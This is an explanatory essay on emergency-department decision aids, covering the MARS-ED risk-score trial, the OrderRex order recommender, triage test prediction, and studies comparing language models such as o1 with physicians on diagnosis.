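### Measuring an intuition

To study clinical intuition, researchers have to turn a doctor's overall impression into answers they can count. The questionnaire in *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* used three questions for this. The first was "Would you be surprised if this patient dies within the next 31 days?" For the other two, doctors rated from 1 to 10 how concerned they were about the patient's health and how severely ill the patient seemed.

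In MARS-ED, doctors answered after fully assessing the patient, so their intuition was a considered judgement that drew on the same blood results as the software. In an earlier study, *"Sick" or "not-sick"*, Wiswell, Tsao and colleagues (2013) used intuition to mean a quick judgement from limited data. They asked emergency physicians for a fast prediction based only on the patient's basic details, main complaint and vital signs.

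The three questions differ in how well they capture what a doctor knows. The question about surprise allows only a yes or no answer, so it cannot separate a patient with a 15% risk of death from one with a 60% risk if neither death would surprise the doctor. The question about concern has a finer scale, but concern is not the same as the chance of death. A doctor may be very concerned about a man of 30 with a bleeding ulcer, who will almost certainly survive with treatment, and less concerned about a woman of 94 with advanced cancer who is comfortable and expects to die soon. Asking doctors for a percentage risk of death would have given their intuition a better chance against the software.

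### What the trial found

The trial randomised 1,303 adults with a median age of 69, all under the care of an internal medicine specialist. Doctors saw the score for 644 patients but not for the other 659. Ninety patients died within 31 days, 45 in each group. The results come from ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026).

| Predictor of death within 31 days | AUROC |
|---|---|
| RISKINDEX | 0.84 |
| How severely ill is the patient? | 0.76 |
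| How concerned are you? | 0.74 |
| Would you be surprised? | 0.73 |
| NEWS and two scores of organ function and severity (SOFA, APACHE II) | 0.65 to 0.75 |

The 95% confidence interval for RISKINDEX ran from 0.78 to 0.90, so its lower end is above the estimates for intuition. The area under the precision-recall curve roughly averages the positive predictive value over all possible thresholds. A useless score would get about 0.07 here, because 6.9% of the patients died. RISKINDEX got 0.33, clearly better than the 0.20 to 0.22 for the intuition questions, but by this measure most of the patients it would flag would survive.

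RISKINDEX also had the advantage of being tested in Maastricht, where it was developed. Even so, its AUROC was lower in the trial than on past records from three other hospitals, where it ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. Scores often do worse when researchers test them on new patients as they arrive. The trial's patients may also have been harder to tell apart by risk, because they were all sick enough to need blood tests and an internist.

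Seeing the score made almost no difference to care. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups. In a subgroup of cases, doctors rated the score's added value as low.

### Why only one plan changed

The trial was too small to detect most effects on patients' health. With 45 deaths in each group, the true effect could have been nearly three fewer or three more deaths per 100 patients. But the trial's size cannot explain why doctors so rarely changed treatment. The researchers had calculated that 784 patients would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points in how often plans changed. Plans changed in one of 644 cases, which makes a true rate above about 0.9% unlikely. Since doctors hardly ever acted on the score, it had almost no way of affecting who died.

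Doctors left nearly every plan unchanged, even though the score differed from what they expected for about half of their patients. It was higher than expected for 26.6% and lower for 24.6%, or about 330 patients in all. The score matched expectations for another 46.8%, and 62.5% of all the patients in the trial were admitted to hospital anyway, which may partly explain why so few plans changed. Knowing how many of the roughly 170 patients with unexpectedly high scores died would help show whether the doctors ignored a useful warning or were right to keep their plans.

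A doctor also cannot tell from a risk of death alone what to do next. Suppose the weak, breathless woman of 68 gets a score well above the average for women of her age, which the software showed for comparison. Her doctor has already decided to admit her, give antibiotics and repeat the ECG. The researchers then ask whether the doctor wants to change anything, and list some options: reassess her, order more tests, change the decision on admission, consult intensive care, or alter any limits on treatment, such as a decision not to attempt resuscitation. More tests are useful only if the doctor has a further diagnosis in mind, and intensive care is useful only if it can offer something the ward cannot. Limits on treatment depend largely on what she wants.

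A low score is even harder to use. Van Geloven (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, argues that a model meant to guide treatment has to estimate the patient's risk under each treatment being considered. RISKINDEX was trained on patients who had received ordinary hospital care, so a low score means a low risk with that care. A young man with a diabetic emergency may be very likely to survive because doctors give him insulin and fluids. If his doctor sent him home because of a low score, the score would no longer describe his risk.

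Doctors also saw the score only after they had made a preliminary plan and had just told a researcher how worried they were. These two commitments may have made them reluctant to change their minds, but other research on the timing of advice suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

### When doctors accept advice

In *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, Born, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 83 studies of computer systems in emergency departments. They separated advice that appears unprompted from advice that doctors look up, and noted whether the advice came before or after the doctor had a working diagnosis. The table gives the number of measured outcomes on which the systems had the intended effect.

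| | Unprompted | Looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Before a working diagnosis | 6 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| After a working diagnosis | 35 of 40 | 1 of 5 |

Born and colleagues attribute the pattern to information overload. Early on, a doctor is taking in the patient's story, appearance and first measurements while dealing with any threat to life, so an alert is one more thing to process. The doctor may still look something up when unsure. Once the doctor has a working diagnosis, there is less to take in and the doctor can consider an objection, but sees no need to look for one. Most of the few early alerts that worked called for a single step, such as a blood culture.

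By this account, the timing in MARS-ED was good, because the advice arrived unprompted after the doctor had formed a view. Unlike MARS-ED, though, most of the late alerts that succeeded flagged a problem with a particular order as the doctor placed it, for example that a head scan was unnecessary under the guidelines or that a drug dose was too high for an elderly patient. Sixteen of 17 studies of alerts about scans found an improvement, as did all 11 studies of alerts about medicines. Risk scores could also work if they came with an instruction. In three studies, software calculated a chest-pain score and identified low-risk patients who could go home, and admissions fell. So the lack of a recommended action probably mattered more in Maastricht than the late timing did.

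The contrast in the table is also less reliable than it looks. Researchers often judged early alerts by whether patients lived longer or left sooner, and late ones by whether doctors ordered fewer scans or safer drugs, which is much easier to achieve. Early alerts improved six of the 11 outcomes that measured how closely or quickly doctors followed the advice, but none of the other nine, which measured admissions, deaths and length of stay. Born and colleagues also gave weak and strong studies equal weight, and had only five outcomes for advice that doctors looked up late.

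Their most encouraging result for patient history came from systems that gave doctors access to old records or made records easier to read. These had the intended effect on 22 of 25 outcomes, and doctors consulted them throughout the visit. Doctors can use a past discharge letter to help with whatever question they have at the time, whereas a risk score predicts only the outcome its developers chose.

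### Attaching a response to the risk

The Taiwanese ECG alert described earlier counts against the idea that advice must name an action. It warned only of a high risk of death, yet doctors gave the flagged patients more intensive care and fewer of them died. Doctors in Maastricht got a score for every patient, and most of the scores gave them no reason to act. The Taiwanese alert went out for only about a tenth of patients, so each one stood out. Those patients had also been admitted to a ward, where closer monitoring was an obvious next step. The trials differ in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered.

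Hospitals in New Jersey used the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score for inpatients, to trigger calls to the rapid response team, a group of staff who go to patients getting worse. When the score rose high enough, the system called the team automatically, so staff did not have to decide what to do next. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports more calls to the team and fewer deaths. Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*.

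That fall is equivalent to a 24% reduction in the odds of death. After adjusting for patients' risk, the researchers found an 18% reduction, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill. The researchers did not randomise patients, and other improvements in care could have contributed. The design is still more promising than the one in Maastricht, because the score prompts a bedside visit from someone who can find out what is wrong.

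### Are decision aids usually better than doctors?

Few researchers have compared decision aids with doctors' unaided judgement. Schriger, Elder and Cooper reviewed every research article published in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015 and found 171 that measured the performance of a decision aid. Forty of these used existing databases, so they could not measure what doctors would have thought. Of the other 131, only 15 compared the aid with unaided judgement. Six comparisons published elsewhere brought the total to 21, and the aid was superior in two of the 21 (JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment*, 2017).

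This is weaker evidence against Meehl's finding that formulas usually match or beat clinicians than it seems, because only 48 of the 171 aids were formal decision instruments. The others included single laboratory tests and scans. A blood test can be very useful to a doctor without outperforming the doctor's whole assessment. A rule that only matches an experienced physician can also be useful to a trainee on a night shift.

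The results depend on the question too. Emergency physicians have mostly compared rules with judgement on diagnosing the patient's current condition. Of the 31 studies in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, 15 concerned blood clots in the lung or leg. For clots in the lung, intuition has done better than the Wells score, a widely used points total for that diagnosis, according to *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*. The review *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* adds that accuracy tends to rise with experience and that the intuition of inexperienced doctors is less certain.

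Studies of chest pain seem to contradict each other because they included different patients. In the study of chest-pain history, ECG and troponin, the odds of a heart attack or threatened heart attack rose by a factor of 29 when doctors ruled the condition in on their overall impression, and fell by a factor of 100 when they ruled it out, though these estimates are imprecise. The overall impression did better than the history, the ECG or the first troponin result alone, as expected, since the doctors used all of them.

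*Utility of the History and Physical Examination* describes a much poorer result from Kline and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.64 among 840 patients with chest pain or breathlessness. But they had left out anyone whose ECG showed clear signs of a heart problem and anyone the treating doctor thought needed admission. Doctors had therefore already used their intuition to remove the patients who worried them, and the study tested how well they could rank the rest, only 23 of whom had the condition. A score could be valuable for this group, even if doctors beat it on chest pain in general.

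Software has predicted later outcomes better than clinicians have, such as death within a month in Maastricht and hospital admission at Mount Sinai. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition would lead us to expect this, because doctors seldom learn which of their patients died three weeks after a visit.

But the task is only part of the explanation. NEWS, SOFA and APACHE II predicted the same outcome in the same MARS-ED patients no better than the doctors did. They were built for other purposes, chiefly to detect deterioration and measure severity in patients already in hospital or intensive care. A formula's consistency is little help unless the formula suits the outcome it is used to predict.

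### Inputs that need an expert

Comparing a decision aid with a clinician can also be misleading because some aids rely partly on the clinician's judgement. The Wells score gives three points, out of a possible 12.5, if the doctor thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, so two doctors can reach different totals for the same patient.

A study at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario in Ottawa looked at this problem in children with abdominal pain. The software ran on a handheld computer and suggested one of three courses: send the child home, keep the child for observation and tests, or call a surgeon for suspected appendicitis. Its rules came from past charts and used 13 facts. Some, such as age and temperature, are the same whoever records them, but others depend on a skilled examination. These include localised guarding, when the muscles over a sore spot tighten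 under the doctor's hand, and rebound tenderness, pain that the doctor provokes by changing the pressure inside the abdomen.

A nine-year-old girl might come in with pain low on her right side. A resident, a doctor still in specialist training, presses there, feels her stomach tighten and records guarding. A senior physician gets her talking about her dog, presses again and finds the muscles soft. The software could recommend a surgeon if the resident enters the findings but observation if the senior physician does, and it cannot detect that the girl was only nervous.

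In *Decision Making by Emergency Room Physicians and Residents*, Farion, Hine and colleagues (2006) analysed what influenced the clinicians' own decisions. The trial enrolled 574 children. Forty staff physicians and 110 residents recorded their findings and predictions without seeing the software's advice. The residents' decisions to call a surgeon depended significantly on three findings from pressing on the abdomen: where it was tender, guarding and rebound tenderness. Staff physicians also relied on guarding and rebound tenderness, but combined them with where the pain was worst, whether it was continuous and whether the child had vomited.

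So the residents relied most on the part of the assessment that residents tend to do least reliably. Farion and colleagues cite an earlier study in which residents and senior doctors examined the same children's abdomens and agreed less than moderately on every part of the examination. In a later article with the same title, Hine, Farion and colleagues (2009) conclude that novices have difficulty obtaining these findings and still use incorrect ones in their decisions.

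The difference between the two groups may be smaller than it appears. The analysis covered 385 children for staff physicians and 294 for residents, so it was more likely to detect weaker influences on the staff. But the device prompted everyone for the same findings, which may have made the residents' reasoning look more like the staff's than it usually was.

Farion and colleagues suggest that the software mark findings that are hard to obtain, explain on the screen how to look for them, let the user enter "uncertain", and warn about implausible values or combinations. These changes are sensible, but they cannot make up for a poor examination, because users can benefit from the knowledge of the experts who designed such a system only if they can already see or feel what those experts could.

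RISKINDEX does not depend on the doctor's experience because it uses laboratory results, such as creatinine, that are measured the same way for every doctor. Less experienced doctors in MARS-ED were worse at predicting death, so they had the most to gain from the score. A better test of its value might be to show it to junior doctors before they settle on a plan, including at night, since the Maastricht researchers worked mainly in office hours, when senior help is easier to find.

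### Photographing how ill someone looks

Photographs of patients' faces might supply some of what RISKINDEX leaves out, without relying on anyone's examination skills. Pearson (2026) reports in *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* that Indra Heckenbach and colleagues trained neural networks on face photographs of more than 27,000 patients at Danish emergency departments. The networks' scores predicted death within 3 and 30 days better than standard scores based on vital signs, blood chemistry or triage level. They also identified patients whom an early warning score had classed as low-risk but who died about as often as those in higher-risk groups.

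A triage nurse uses this sort of cue when she says that a patient looks ill, and the Danish result suggests that at least part of it is visible in a single picture. But the study compared the face score with other scores, not with the judgement of clinicians who had seen the same faces. The doctors in Maastricht had seen their patients' faces as well as the blood results, yet a model using the blood results alone predicted death better. The doctors may have noticed the right signs but given them the wrong weight. Researchers could test whether the face score adds anything to doctors' own look at the patient by asking them for a percentage risk before and after showing them the score.

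## Recommending tests and treatments from past orders

An order recommender lists possible next steps, such as a scan, a blood culture or a drug, whereas doctors using a risk score like the one in Maastricht must work out the next steps themselves. Researchers at Stanford University built an order recommender with the method online shops use to show customers what else buyers of the same book bought.

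Jonathan Chen, who had a doctorate in computer science before he trained as a doctor, had the idea for a system he called OrderRex while he was an intern at Stanford Hospital. He was admitting patients with rare diseases and did not always know how to treat them. Stanford Health Policy's *Could OrderRex become the Amazon of EMRs?* reports that he thought of reading the chart of a similar patient whom an experienced clinician had treated, then wondered why he should stop at one chart. OrderRex predicts what other doctors would order next, which is not necessarily what would help the patient most.

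### Counting which orders go together

Chen, Goldstein and colleagues describe the method step by step in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*. The program first turns each patient's stay into a timeline of items, such as a diagnosis, an abnormal blood result or a scan order. For every pair of items, it counts the patients who had both within 24 hours of each other. The time limit matters because two antibiotics ordered within the same hour probably belong to one plan, while orders several days apart may be unrelated.

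For a new patient, the program looks up the counts for everything already on the timeline and ranks 1,270 possible orders. It can rank them by conditional probability, the share of past patients with item A who also had order B:

P(B | A) = patients with both A and B ÷ patients with A

It can instead rank them by how much more common B is among patients with A than among everyone else. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 came in breathless.

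| Order | Breathless patients (1,000) | Other patients (9,000) | Probability if breathless | Ratio to other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full blood count | 900 | 7,650 | 90% | 1.06 |
| Blood test for heart failure | 400 | 540 | 40% | 6.7 |
| CT scan of the lung arteries | 300 | 90 | 30% | 30 |

Ranking by probability puts the blood count first and the CT scan last, and ranking by the ratio reverses that order. The probability list will match more of what the doctor does, but many of its items will be orders nobody forgets. The ratio list brings up orders specific to breathlessness, but 70% of the breathless patients never had the CT scan it puts first.

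Ratios are also unreliable when an order is rare. A test that two breathless patients had and nobody else did would have an infinite ratio. The Stanford team therefore dropped items that appeared fewer than 256 times. For the second kind of ranking, they replaced the raw ratio with a statistical test of how unlikely the imbalance would be by chance.

The two rankings also differ in real data. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* (Ip, Prahalad and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to children referred to Stanford's hormone specialists. The specialists ordered a free thyroxine test for 57.7% of children with a low level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, which suggests an overactive thyroid, and a total tri-iodothyronine test for 42.3%. They ordered free thyroxine about as often for children without that result, but they were 16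 times as likely to order total tri-iodothyronine for children with it. Nearly all the specialists considered both tests appropriate, so a useful list would need to include both.

### How well the counts predict

Chen and his colleagues trained the recommender on records from 2012 and tested it on patients admitted in 2013. They gave it data from the first four hours of each admission, roughly the time a patient spends in the emergency department, and compared its suggestions with what doctors ordered over the next 24 hours. It had an AUROC of 0.92, and 37% of its top ten suggestions matched an order.

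The 37% is more informative than the AUROC. Most of the 1,270 orders are irrelevant to any one patient, and a program gets a high AUROC largely by ranking those at the bottom, where no doctor will look. In the children's clinic, a list of the most common orders, the same for every child, already had an AUROC of 0.88. Tailoring the list to each child raised the AUROC to 0.95 and the share of correct suggestions among the top four from 37% to 48%.

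Four years of records, covering nearly three times as many patients, predicted the 2013 orders slightly less well than records from 2012 alone. Practice had changed over those years. Because of the swine flu pandemic, the orders most strongly associated with pneumonia in 2009 included influenza tests, isolation and an antiviral drug. By 2012, antibiotics dominated the list. Orders for chemotherapy changed much less, and those for chest pain and breathlessness fell in between.

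### Five simulated emergencies

In *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied what doctors would do with the suggestions. They gave 34 licensed physicians five simulated emergency cases and a screen for entering orders, and randomly assigned whether the recommender was available for each case.

Physicians spent a similar time on each case with the recommender (6.7 minutes) as without it, but placed more orders (17.1 against 15.8). The recommender's lists contained 59% of the orders they placed, compared with 41% for manual search results. Physicians ordered 25% of the items the recommender listed, compared with 17% of those that manual searches returned.

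The recommender was a better way of finding orders than typing their names, even though physicians did not order three-quarters of what it listed. The extra 1.3 orders per case could be tests that the physicians would otherwise have forgotten, as the developers hoped, or tests that the patient did not need. Comparing the suggestions with the physicians' orders cannot show which, because it uses those orders as the standard for a correct suggestion. The comparison may also overstate the recommender's accuracy, since seeing a test on the screen can prompt a physician to order it, and that order then counts as a correct prediction.

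The physicians were positive about the recommender and thought it would help their workflow. However, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) report in *ClinicNet* that user testing also found some anxiety about suggestions from algorithms that are hard to interpret. They replaced the pair counts with a neural network that predicted both individual orders and which of the hospital's existing order sets a doctor would open. An order set is a ready-made list that a committee writes for a situation such as admission with pneumonia, and doctors already trust these lists.

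In past records, doctors had placed 32% of the orders the network predicted, compared with 15% of those in the order sets they had opened. The network's predictions and the order sets each included just under half of the orders doctors placed. A committee's order set for pneumonia has to cover everyone with the condition, so much of it will not apply to a particular patient, and ordering all of it would mean unnecessary tests.

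### Common practice and good practice

All these figures measure agreement with past doctors, who may have been wrong. *OrderRex*, an Atlas of Science summary of Chen and colleagues' project, raises the question of whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". They acknowledge that their results offer "no assurance" that common orders reflect good decisions.

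Chen assumes that doctors already make their best guess for each patient. If so, pooling thousands of guesses should cancel out individual doctors' mistakes, but it cannot cancel out mistakes that most doctors share. Goldberg's statistical models similarly outperformed the clinicians whose judgements they copied.

How much this matters depends on what most doctors do. Atlas of Science reports that as many as a quarter of patients with a heart attack do not get the aspirin they should. Because most patients do get it, a list ranked by probability would put aspirin near the top, where it could remind doctors who had not ordered it. But the article also reports that overall compliance with guidelines can be as low as 20%. A treatment that only one in five eligible patients receives would rank below many less useful orders. This kind of recommender can therefore bring doctors who fall short up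 to the usual standard, but it does little to raise a standard that is too low and may help keep it low.

An obvious remedy is to learn only from the best doctors. To try this, Chen's group sorted 1,822 clinicians by whether more or fewer of their patients died within 30 days than expected. They trained one recommender on patients of the 397 clinicians whose patients had unusually low mortality, and another on patients of clinicians in general. They compared both recommenders' suggestions for six common admission diagnoses with clinical guidelines.

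| Source of the suggestions | AUROC against guidelines | AUROC against care of patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The hospital's order sets | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.78 |

The general recommender, trained on all clinicians' orders, did best on both measures, and its agreement with guidelines is the strongest evidence that it learned something better than habit. Its advantage over the selective recommender, trained on doctors with low patient mortality, is less convincing because the general one learned from 5,230 patients and the selective one from 1,046. That difference alone may explain the result. Training both on equal numbers of patients would show whether learning from low-mortality doctors improves the recommendations. Death rates are also a crude way to identify good doctors,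 because several clinicians usually share a patient and chance has a large effect. Still, a single hospital would probably do better to train on all its clinicians' orders, since selecting a few doctors means discarding most of its records.

Ip and colleagues instead asked 12 of the clinic's specialists which suggestions were appropriate. The specialists approved of most of the top four for each condition. The exceptions show how the list can include tests ordered out of habit. For children with obesity, free thyroxine tied for third because the specialists had ordered it for 25.6% of them. Yet they ordered it less than half as often for these children as for the clinic's other patients, and only 42% considered it appropriate. It ranked just above a blood fat test, which guidelines recommend and all 12 specialists endorsed. Ranking by the ratio of order rates between these children and other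 patients would have put the blood fat test well ahead. The specialists judged only what was on the list, so the survey could not be used to find necessary tests that the list omitted.

Once a recommender is in daily use, doctors will accept some of its suggestions, and the resulting orders will enter the records used to train the next version. A test that was already ordered slightly too often could then be ordered more each year, and the rising count would seem to confirm that doctors wanted it. Retraining on the newest records, which gave the best predictions at Stanford, would speed this up.

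### What a record of orders leaves out

Suppose the physician treating the weak, breathless 68-year-old woman considers a clot in her lung but decides against a CT scan, because the patient's daughter says a scan at another hospital two days ago was clear. The timeline shows a breathless patient and no CT scan. It would look the same if the woman had refused the scan, or if the physician had never thought of a clot. The recommender counts all three cases as breathless patients for whom doctors did not order the scan, although only the last involves an oversight.

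The orders that doctors do place are ambiguous too. Weber and Kohane (2013) point out in *Extracting Physician Group Intelligence from Electronic Health Records* that a test result directly measures something about the patient's health, but the decision to order the test depends on several factors. One physician orders a scan because she suspects a clot. Another doubts there is a clot but orders the scan because the ward won't accept the patient without it. A program that learns from both will suggest the scan for similar patients even at a hospital whose wards don't require one.

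This is a serious loss, because much of an expert's work is choosing between alternatives. Irvine's consultants thought of one plan and then looked for reasons it might be wrong. An order entry records the plan they settled on but not the reasons they considered. A language model could find some of these reasons in the notes, but doctors seldom write down every test they decided against.

A doctor's orders reflect some of what she noticed. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* observes that a troponin order usually means the physician already suspects a heart attack. The recommender can use that order to suggest what normally comes next, so it benefits from a bedside impression that no sensor recorded. But if the doctor is wrong about the heart attack, her first orders will bring up more tests and drugs for a heart attack, and the list will make her plan more complete without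 any check on whether it is right. By contrast, the late alerts that worked best in Born and colleagues' review warned against a particular order as the doctor placed it.

### Predicting orders at triage

More recent work tries to predict tests from what staff know when the patient arrives, before a doctor's orders can reveal the answer. Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, used 13,115 adult visits from a US national survey to predict whether a patient would have at least one of 20 common laboratory tests or panels. Vital signs, medical history and other coded data gave an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the patient's complaint in free text raised it to 0.83.

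Zhang and colleagues hope that such models will reduce unnecessary testing, but this one was trained only to predict whether a test took place, so it would predict needless tests as readily as necessary ones. Its inputs also included insurance. In the survey, 49% of uninsured patients had a test, compared with 60% of those with private insurance. Differences in age or in the proportion of injuries may explain some of that gap. But if a hospital used the predictions as advice, the software could recommend fewer tests for people because they were uninsured.

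An Australian prototype, ED-POST, uses similar predictions to show staff how ordering varies. It draws on more than 8 million encounters and 25 million tests at 35 facilities, according to *Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering*. It can calculate the probability that a patient will have each test from the presenting problem, triage category, age, sex and hospital. Because the hospital is one of the inputs, a department could compare its ordering with that of other departments for the same kind of patient. If one department ordered a clotting test for 70% of such patients and another for 20%, at least one of those rates would need explaining. Doctors could not tell which from the percentages alone, but they would have a reason to discuss the difference. The evaluation was qualitative and aimed at improving the design, so it did not measure any effect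 on patients.

### Language models that propose orders

Language models can use far more of the record than a table of paired items can, but the objection about common practice still applies if they are trained to predict the same thing. *EHR-R1* (2025) describes a model for health records whose tasks include suggesting the next order from the sequence of events in a hospital, which is the same task as Stanford's but with a more powerful model.

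Developers can instead design the model to follow a standard other than past behaviour. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* describes models that propose scans in line with radiology guidelines. The researchers also tested the models as assistants to medical students and emergency medicine residents, who ordered scans for simulated patients online. Following guidelines avoids popular but useless tests only to the extent that the guidelines are sound. According to Atlas of Science, up to 90% of guideline recommendations lack high-quality evidence for or against them. Without such evidence, an experienced doctor's decision to depart from a guideline may be as defensible as following it.

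Language models can also suggest changes to a hospital's order sets instead of advising on individual patients. A committee can then reject a bad suggestion once, before it reaches a doctor treating a patient. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* describes several models that work together to propose additions and removals. Three physicians who build order sets rated the proposals for nine sets on accuracy, usefulness, feasibility and impact. The researchers separately checked each proposal against a year of orders, counting an addition as consistent with practice if doctors already ordered the item more often than three-quarters of the others. With separate checks, it is possible to find additions that physicians consider useful but seldom order, which a recommender based on frequency would rank too low for anyone to see.

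## Computer-generated diagnoses, on records and in working departments

A doctor seeing a new patient usually considers several possible diagnoses, together called a differential diagnosis, and orders tests to narrow them down. Researchers have tried to produce such lists by computer since the 1950s. They have mostly tested the software on written cases, especially the difficult ones in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and language models now do well on these. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* that o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 such cases.

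People who write up published cases already know the diagnosis and tend to keep the details that lead to it. Records from a working emergency department are messier, so Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1, the full version of the model, on them. It still did better than two experienced physicians. Results have been much less impressive when researchers gave diagnostic software to doctors on shift. In a Swiss trial, the doctors used the software but their patients did no better, and in a more recent study, the doctors gradually stopped using it.

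### Seventy-six patients in Boston

The team described its method most fully in a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). It randomly selected patients who had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center during a two-week period and been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. For each patient, it extracted the information in the record at three points. At triage, the record contained the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note, triage level and presumptive diagnosis. By the second point, it also contained the emergency doctors' history, examination and reasoning, as well as blood results and scan reports. By the third, it also included the admitting team's notes.

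At each point, o1, the older model GPT-4o and two senior physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses, working only from the record. Two other senior physicians had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on the final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5 by how close it came to that diagnosis. To hide who had written each list, a program reduced it to disease names, spelled out abbreviations and ranked the names in a uniform format. An emergency physician compared 100 of the reformatted lists with the originals and found one that the program had garbled.

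The published results cover 76 patients. The table gives the share of lists that included the final diagnosis or one very close to it.

| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, and the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. By admission, o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The physicians differed from each other by 5 to 9 percentage points, so a third physician might have come close to o1.

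The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing their disagreements. That makes the percentages less precise, but it should not favour either side if the graders could not tell whose list they were reading. One grader answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of the lists. The other did so for 83.6% and correctly named the source of 15.2%, so nearly all of that grader's guesses were right. A preference for or against AI could therefore have affected about one list in seven, too few to explain much of the lead at triage.

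Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a clot in the lung who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug was not working. The AI model pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and this turned out to be the explanation. A doctor with enough time could also have found the lupus in the patient's records.

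### What the comparison leaves out

Some news reports said that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objected in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that the study had not tested any emergency doctors. Both physicians in the study were internists, who have much less practice at working out what is wrong from a triage note. Panthagani pointed out that o1 was ahead at the two stages where emergency doctors usually take the lead, and no better at admission, where internists do. But the gap might have narrowed anyway, because by then the record contained the admitting team's assessment and there was less left to work out. Giving the same records to emergency physicians would show which explanation is right.

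Panthagani's main objection is that an emergency doctor's first task is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. If the weak, breathless woman of 68 turned out to be reacting badly to a new medicine, an emergency physician limited to five diagnoses might have listed a heart attack, a clot in the lung, sepsis, internal bleeding and heart failure. That list would score poorly, even though these are the conditions to rule out first. She suggests instead measuring how often a model misses deadly diagnoses.

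Brodeur and colleagues ran a similar test on teaching cases. Using the information available at triage, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Its score was not significantly higher than those of GPT-4, senior physicians or residents, but 18 cases were too few to detect anything but a large difference.

The emergency records also included the triage nurse's presumptive diagnosis and, by the second point, the emergency doctor's written reasoning. The two internists had the same information as o1, so the comparison was fair, but all three were giving second opinions. The study did not grade the diagnoses of the doctors who treated these patients, so it cannot show how often o1 would have suggested something they had not already thought of.

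Working from text handicapped the internists too, since they normally see the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, said in an interview with Narang (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*) that language models are very good at combining information a physician has gathered, or at collecting it by talking to a patient. But he thinks they are poor at examining patients, hearing the hesitation in their voices and phoning other people to find out more, all of which he does when making a diagnosis. He also told NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that o1 would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had been an inpatient for a month.

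Rodman and his colleagues accept much of the criticism. In their paper, they call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions are often about triage, disposition and immediate treatment. Rodman, who sees the models as a second set of eyes, told Narang that the study shows their diagnostic skill is real and not just a product of tidy test cases, but that using them may still make no difference to patients.

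Since o1 dates from December 2024, its scores probably understate what current models could do with the same records. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well. A better model would still need testing on patients who go home. Everyone in the Boston experiment was ill enough to be admitted. Most emergency patients are not, and giving their doctors a list of five serious possibilities could lead to tests the patients don't need.

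### Longer lists and more tests

The same problem appeared in an early study that tested language models on decisions instead of diagnoses. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and Kornblith (2024) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo the notes of emergency patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and asked whether to admit each patient, order a scan and prescribe antibiotics. According to HCPLive (2024), resident physicians did better than the models on everything except antibiotics. The models had high sensitivity but low specificity, so they often recommended care the patient did not need.

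In an emergency department, that kind of caution would lead to many unnecessary admissions. Suppose 130 of 1,000 patients need a bed, and a model correctly flags 95% of them but has a specificity of 60% (both figures are invented). It would recommend admission for about 124 patients who need it and 348 who don't. If the hospital followed these recommendations, it would need more than three times as many beds.

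Both GPT models are long out of date, but their successors may still recommend too much care. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Some of the extra tests may have been worth doing, but the cost difference does not show which ones would have found something.

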